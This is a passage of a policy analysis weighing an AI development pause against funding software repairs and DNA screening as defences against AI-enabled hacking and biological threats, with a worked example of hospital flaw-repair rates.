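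The time gained from a pause would help defenders only as much as they used it to repair flaws. For example, a hospital's systems might contain 1,000 flaws. If staff repaired 20 a month while new software added 15, the total would fall by 30 over a six-month pause. If money and AI tools raised repairs to 40 a month, it would fall by 150. If new software added flaws faster than staff could repair them, the total would rise. In all three cases hundreds of flaws would remain, and an attacker may need only one, so the hospital would gain much more by repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

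This suggests that money for repairs should come before a pause, or at least with it. Automation could also speed up repairs. ENISA expects that some critical service providers may have to let software install patches without human approval, but it warns that automatic updates can break systems and that checking AI-written patches may become the next bottleneck. American officials partly blamed the outages of November 2026 on hurried upgrades, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

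For hacking, a partial pause can shorten the defenders' window, because defenders would lose some or all of their lead over attackers who use open-weight models. A pause that included every developer would avoid this and give hospitals longer to install fixes before more capable attackers appeared. Companies can also lengthen the window without pausing training by restricting a finished model to vetted defenders for longer, though this works only until a rival releases a similar model.

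For biology, screening and a pause hardly conflict. Screening does not need a more capable general model, so a pause would not weaken it, and a screening law would not make a pause harder to adopt. A pause could still add protection, because safeguards do not last on open-weight models and Amodei thinks defences against a new pathogen would take years even in the best case. Screening partly makes up for these weaknesses, but ChinaTalk points out that a system that works 99.9% of the time can still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. A pause could delay models that would help someone find it.

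Such a pause would have to last for years to continue until better biological defences are built. Even a pause from December 2026 until the American screening policy takes full effect would last about ten months, and the rules would still not cover privately funded buyers when it ended.
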